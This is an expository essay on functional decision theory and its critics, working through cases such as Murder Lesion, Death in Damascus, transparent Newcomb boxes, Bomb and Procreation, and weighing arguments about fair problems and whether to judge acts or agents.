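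### Murder Lesion

A case from James Joyce is harder for FDT. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot and cares only about how her country will fare. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth -30 because it would enrage him, and not shooting is worth 0. In her population, 20% of people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and everyone who shoots misses, while 10% of those without it shoot, and everyone who shoots hits.

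In a group of 100 people, 16 with the lesion and 8 without it will shoot. Someone who shoots therefore has a two-thirds chance of having the lesion and an expected payoff of about -16.7, so EDT recommends not shooting.

A CDT agent who starts from the 20% figure values shooting at 0.2 × -30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But as she becomes more confident that she will shoot, she also becomes more confident that she has the lesion, which makes shooting look worse. On Joyce's account she ends up 25% confident that she has it, where both options are worth 0. Levinstein and Soares object that if the lesion and shooting went together almost perfectly, such agents would shoot a quarter of the time and average -7.5. They find it irrational that CDT agents "do predictably worse than agents who never shoot".

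FDT's recommendation depends on how the lesion works, which Joyce's description leaves open. In the version that Levinstein and Soares work out, everyone has one of two algorithms. With probability y, one shoots automatically and the other abstains automatically. Otherwise, both do whatever FDT recommends. People with the lesion are more likely to have the shooting algorithm. But everyone follows FDT's advice with probability 1 - y, so the lesion is no more common among those who follow it than in the whole population. Shooting is worth 2 on average to people who follow the advice, so recommending it adds 2 × (1 - y), and FDT recommends shooting.

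EDT might also recommend smoking in this version. As in the tickle defense, an agent who knows that she is deliberating, and that neither automatic response has taken over, can put the chance of the lesion at 20% whatever she decides. If she can't tell whether she is deliberating or responding automatically, her choice is still evidence about the lesion.

Levinstein and Soares grant that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. The gap can be large. Suppose y is 0.9, and the shooting algorithm is found in eight-ninths of people with the lesion and one-ninth of people without it. If FDT recommended abstaining, 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of those without it would shoot, as in Joyce's case. Because FDT recommends shooting, the figures rise to 90% and 20%. This version isn't quite Joyce's problem, since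 no choice of numbers gives his rates once FDT recommends shooting. People who shoot then average about -11.2, while those who abstain get 0. Yet the average for the whole population improves from -4.0 to -3.8, which is the gain of 2 - 2y.

FDT thus does well if we ask what difference its recommendation makes, but badly if we compare shooters with abstainers. Its defenders may prefer the first test, but they use the second against their rivals when they point out that one-boxers end up rich, or complain that CDT agents do worse here than people who never shoot. A causal theorist could likewise attribute those losses to factors that CDT agents can't control. If FDT's defenders rely only on the first test, their appeal to the utility agents achieve already assumes their view of what depends on an agent's decision.

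### Between a lesion and a predictor

FDT's recommendations so far assume a clear distinction between processes that depend on the agent's decision function and processes that don't. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no sharp line between them. If a lesion-like process gives people a tendency to one-box and also puts money in their boxes through some mindless mechanism, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If instead another person examines the process, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and fills the box, FDT presumably recommends taking only one.

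MacAskill finds it arbitrary that a person in the middle should matter so much, especially since she might only half understand what she is doing. One could also make the process itself gradually more complicated until it amounted to a predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice, which he thinks very implausible.

FDT's defenders can deny that the presence of a person makes the difference. If the person in the middle knows only that people with this condition tend to one-box, she is like the predictor who knows only that the agent is Scottish, and Fiona takes both boxes. If she works out how someone with the condition would reason, she has modeled the decision function. This distinction classifies the clear cases, but there will still be cases in between.

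Demski replied to MacAskill that every theory of expected utility has such switching points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a small change can reverse the advice. CDT's advice can also flip when an agent becomes slightly more confident in one causal structure than in another.

FDT can treat uncertainty about dependence in the same way, because the general formula in Levinstein and Soares's manuscript lets an agent divide her confidence among several graphs and take a weighted average. Suppose Fiona gives probability w to the graph in which the prediction depends on her decision function. One-boxing is better by $979,000 if that graph is right and worse by $1,000 if it isn't, so she should one-box if w is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. Near that threshold the two options are worth almost the same, so it matters little which one FDT recommends.

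This is the best reply available, but it works only for an agent who is unsure whether there is any dependence. MacAskill can stipulate that the agent knows every physical detail of the process. If dependence is all or nothing, w then jumps from 0 to 1 at some point in his sequence, and the advantage of one-boxing jumps from -$1,000 to $979,000. To avoid this, FDT's defenders would have to say that a process's dependence on the agent's decision function comes in degrees, as Demski suggested with his fairy tale example. They don't yet have a way to measure the degree.

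## Death in Damascus, transparent boxes, and which theory earns more

Two-boxers don't accept that CDT goes wrong in Newcomb's problem, so FDT's defenders have looked for cases where CDT's advice is harder to defend. Levinstein and Soares start from a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus, who tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." He flees to Aleppo, where Death had been planning to find him.

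In Levinstein and Soares's version, the agent can stay in Damascus for free or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000. She knows that Death is a perfect predictor, that he decided yesterday which city to visit and can't change his plan, and that she will die if she is in that city tomorrow.

An FDT agent stays. Death's plan depends on the output of her decision function, so she expects to meet him in either city, and staying saves a dollar. An EDT agent stays too, because choosing either city would be evidence that Death will be there.

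A CDT agent can't settle on an answer, because she holds Death's location fixed when she compares the cities. If she is sure she will stay, she expects Death in Damascus, so she thinks fleeing would save her life. Once she is sure she will flee, she expects Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better.

As in Murder Lesion, Joyce's solution is for her to revise her beliefs until both options are worth the same. Let q be her probability that she will stay, which is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus. By CDT's formula:

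- Staying: (1 - q) × $1,000
- Fleeing: q × $1,000 - $1

If q is 0.9, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. She knows she tends to do what CDT favors, so this result should make her more confident that she will flee, which lowers q. She recalculates until q reaches 0.5005. Joyce holds that she may then either stay or flee. Levinstein and Soares suppose that she decides by tossing a mental coin weighted to match q, and that Death can foresee the result. She then flees 49.95% of the time, and when she does, she pays a dollar and dies anyway.

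This costs her only about fifty cents on average. More strangely, she ends up valuing each option at $499.50, as if she had an even chance of survival, even though she is certain that she will die.

### Random Coin and Death on Olympus

This mismatch has worse consequences in a case that the philosopher Arif Ahmed published in 2014. Fleeing is now free, and somebody offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land. If she buys it and uses it to choose her city, she has a 50% chance of living. If she doesn't, she will certainly die.

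Under CDT, she should not buy the coin. She values staying at (1 - q) × $1,000 and fleeing at q × $1,000, and one of these is always at least $500. The coin gives her an even chance wherever Death is, so after paying for it she values it at $499. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine their CDT agent, Carl, declining the coin and saying, "I'd rather take my chances with certain death." Under FDT and EDT, the coin is also worth $499, but choosing a city without it is worth nothing.

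Schwarz replies that most causal theorists would deny that CDT gets this case wrong. He knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. A causal theorist can say that Death is already committed to one of the two cities, and that the coin can only send the agent to a city she could have gone to for free. That position is consistent, but it requires the agent to refuse to pay a dollar for the coin while certain that she will die without it. Levinstein and Soares concede in a note that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin. Their manuscript calls the counterexamples to CDT and EDT "fatal", but they dropped the word from the published abstract.

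Death on Olympus is designed to be a problem for every standard version of CDT. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, or $500 after paying for the climb.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
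|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | -1 | -1 | 500 |

In every column, both cities have higher payoffs than Olympus. CDT therefore rules out the climb, and an agent who follows it meets Death in one of the cities and gets 0. FDT and EDT compare only the cases in which Death is where the agent goes, so they recommend climbing, which yields 500.

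Levinstein and Soares mention one possible exception, an unusual version of CDT by Wolfgang Spohn that also one-boxes. But the example is weaker because it so closely resembles Newcomb's problem. In both problems, one option has a lower payoff whatever was predicted, but agents who choose it do better when the predictions are right. A two-boxer who already accepts that one-boxers end up richer can accept that climbers do better too. Random Coin is harder for him to dismiss, because neither city beats the coin under both predictions. He can reject the coin by dominance only if he counts a free mental coin toss as one of the agent's options.

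### Transparent boxes

FDT and EDT agree about these three cases. They disagree about Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if he expects the agent to take only that box when she sees both full. She sees the million. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, since she knows she would get $1,001,000 that way and $1,000,000 from box B alone. FDT recommends taking only box B.

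The difference comes from how FDT treats observations. A CDT or EDT agent who sees a full box remains certain that it is full while she compares her options. For Fiona, an observation is an input to her decision function. Her graph has one variable for the function's output on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty one. When she sees the million, she intervenes on the first variable, but she doesn't hold the box's contents fixed in her hypotheticals. The contents still depend on the prediction, which depends on the variable she is setting.

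Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate, and that Fiona would take both boxes if she saw box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares then compare two outputs for the case in which she sees it full:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The final $1,000 in each sum comes from cases in which she finds the box empty and follows her output for an empty box instead. (The paper misprints the first product in the second sum, $10,010, as "$110,00".) So Fiona takes one box while looking at the million. When she imagines taking both, she imagines she would probably have seen an empty box.

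Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this looks strange, but point out that CDT and EDT agents would also commit in advance to one-boxing if they could. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, because looking into the box costs her the million. They add that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone dying in the desert only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Many people think he should pay but would take both transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares suspect is a framing effect. However, the hitchhiker has another reason to pay, because he made a promise to someone who saved his life. If he cares enough about that, he should also pay according to CDT.

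### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses a case called Bomb to attack FDT's treatment of observations. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left only if he expected her to take Right. His failure rate was one in a trillion trillion. He left a note saying that he expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

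FDT recommends Left, even though she can see a bomb in it. If her decision function outputs Left, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and left no bomb, so she saves $100. The tiny chance of burning would outweigh the $100 only if she valued avoiding that death at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. FDT violates the principle in Bomb and when Fiona leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box.

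One commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, the real agent can still take Right when she sees a bomb without changing the forecast, and FDT recommends Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a July 2026 forum post, removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor forecast what she would do if she saw the bomb, in which case FDT again recommends Left.

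The MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replied that Guaranteed Payoffs would prevent people from profiting from bets they would want to have accepted. Suppose a predictor offers to toss a fair coin. The agent gets $2 if she wins and owes him $1 if she loses, but he pays her only if he predicts that she would have paid him had she lost. Someone willing to pay gains fifty cents per toss on average. But once she has lost, she is certain that paying will only cost her a dollar, so the principle forbids it. A predictor who foresees this won't pay her when she wins.

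The same commenter compared MacAskill's verdict on Bomb with calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. But the passengers didn't know about the crash when they boarded, whereas the agent can see the bomb when she chooses. The comparison works only if we should judge her choice by what she knew earlier, and MacAskill denies that. The commenter accepted that this assumption needs to be justified, and that the case for it hadn't been as compelling as it should be.

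Abram Demski defends taking Left by arguing that a decision problem must come with some process that predictably puts agents into it, and that we should judge an agent by how well she does across everything the process might have produced. By that standard, an agent who takes Left loses nothing except in one case in a trillion trillion. MacAskill objected that an agent who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, and has since learned that she prefers hummus, would then have to order avocado. Demski replied that the standard applies to rules for responding to evidence, and that the best rule is to order hummus on learning that one prefers it. This answers the sandwich objection, but it doesn't explain why an agent should keep following a rule once she can see that it will kill her.

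Defenders can at least say that almost no FDT agent will ever face the bomb, but *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a case where this defense isn't available. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes each person only if he predicts that she will painfully cut off her leg thirty years later. He is right 99.9% of the time. FDT tells her to cut it off, even though she has already been awake for thirty years, so nearly every FDT agent who wakes loses a leg. A defender can answer that the predictor almost never wakes people who would keep the leg.

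Some defenders add that the agent can't rule out being the simulation herself, in which case her choice could affect whether the predictor wakes her. The post replies that we can stipulate that simulations aren't conscious, so she would know she isn't one. A self-interested simulation would also have no reason to care what happened to the original.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the basis of "utility achieved". They think FDT's followers get more of what they want, and that this should matter more than whether the advice seems odd. One-boxers who support EDT use the same kind of argument. Schwarz observes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that it is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at any length in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

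Causal theorists traditionally answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can do this. They imagine a predictor who gives money to followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Getting rich that way wouldn't make the theory correct. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is similar, because its predictor fills the box for anyone he expects to take only that box, regardless of how the agent reaches her decision.

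Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they admit that they can't define fairness formally. For example, suppose somebody has a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the agent's act, yet Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare her result with Carl's when the copy is of Carl, but they have no general method for finding the matching problem.

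Schwarz asks what "depends" means in the definition of a fair problem that FDT's defenders use. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. He thinks FDT may do better than its rivals in many fair problems if "depends" is read as FDT's defenders read it, but that reading is tailored to their theory.

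Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which one-boxers do badly. The agent may again take just an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. This time a demon has worked out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It leaves the opaque box empty if she would one-box there and puts $1,000,000 in it if she would two-box. Everyone now takes both boxes, but those who would two-box in the original problem leave with $1,001,000, while those who would one-box leave with $1,000.

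Schwarz sees no reason to call this case less fair than the original. Yudkowsky and Soares had already classed a similar case as unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Their definition separates this case from the original only for someone who thinks that the contents of the opaque box in the original depend on the agent's choice. A causal theorist thinks that the agent has no influence over the opaque box in either case.

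### Success in a situation and success over a lifetime

Even if everyone agreed on a list of fair problems, which theory earns more would depend on which agents we compare. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish an agent's secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless she sends $1,000. The secret would also incriminate the blackmailer, who therefore starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running. Fiona, who follows FDT, refuses, so a good predictor leaves her alone. If the blackmailer had a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that Fiona would pay, refusing would cost Fiona $900 on average, less than the $1,000 she would lose by paying. She would then refuse even after being blackmailed, and lose $1,000,000 where a CDT or EDT agent would lose $1,000.

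Schwarz thinks refusing at that point is "insane". Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Similarly, among people who see a million in the transparent box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. FDT's followers do better only if we also count how seldom they receive such letters and how often they see the million.

Schwarz agrees that these effects matter when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But the best design would depend on the environment, since somebody might set out to punish agents who follow FDT. He would rather build a CDT agent who cares about other people and is vengeful enough to ruin a blackmailer rather than pay. One reader objected that people often judge our character when deciding whether to trust us, whereas demons who reward two-boxers are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care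 about integrity and reputation, which can make cooperation the best choice even under CDT.

His Procreation case is meant to show that FDT can do worse even over a lifetime. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. An FDT agent therefore has children, and his life is much worse than that of a CDT agent, who has none.

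Some readers objected that the story is inconsistent, because the father's own existence would have to depend on his choice in the same way, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replied that the man only has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and needn't be certain of it. Another reader pointed out that, by FDT's reckoning, the FDT agent is choosing between a miserable life and no life, while the CDT agent is choosing between a miserable life and a good one.

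The comparison also depends on which theory the fathers followed. A CDT agent whose father followed FDT exists because his father accepted a miserable life, and the son can then refuse to do the same. If his father had followed CDT, the son would probably never have been born. So Procreation shows that a CDT agent can do better than FDT agents when his father followed FDT, but not that a family of CDT agents would do better than a family of FDT agents.

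### Judging acts or agents

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are unclear about what they are evaluating. CDT and EDT judge acts. When Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT's followers get more utility, they seem to be judging ways of making decisions, and then calling an act right because the best way of making decisions leads to it. But the standard for judging an act can differ from the best way of choosing one. In chess, for example, the player who delivers checkmate wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows sensible rules about openings and the value of pieces.

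Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be odd to hide decision theory textbooks from her for fear that she would learn the correct theory and do worse. MacAskill answers that which theory he would want her to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. In our world he would want her to use rough rules of thumb, because nobody's brain can do the calculations that any of the three theories requires.

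He proposes applying CDT to acts and characters separately, much as a causal theorist can endorse a disposition to one-box but not the act. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of split. They prefer to call a decision procedure rational only if the best theory endorses using it, and by CDT's own standard, agents should stop using CDT for future problems with predictors. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that consequence.

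*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests that FDT's supporters could accept the critics' use of the word "rational". Both sides agree that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. An agent could therefore make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Out of loyalty to her earlier self, she would then pay the driver after leaving the desert and take the box with the bomb, without claiming that either act was rational.

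This doesn't quite reproduce FDT. By causal standards, the commitment helps only with forecasts made after it, whereas FDT recommends one-boxing even to someone who first thinks about such problems when she is standing in front of the boxes. The post replies that hardly anyone has a predictor who studied them closely enough before the commitment for this to matter.
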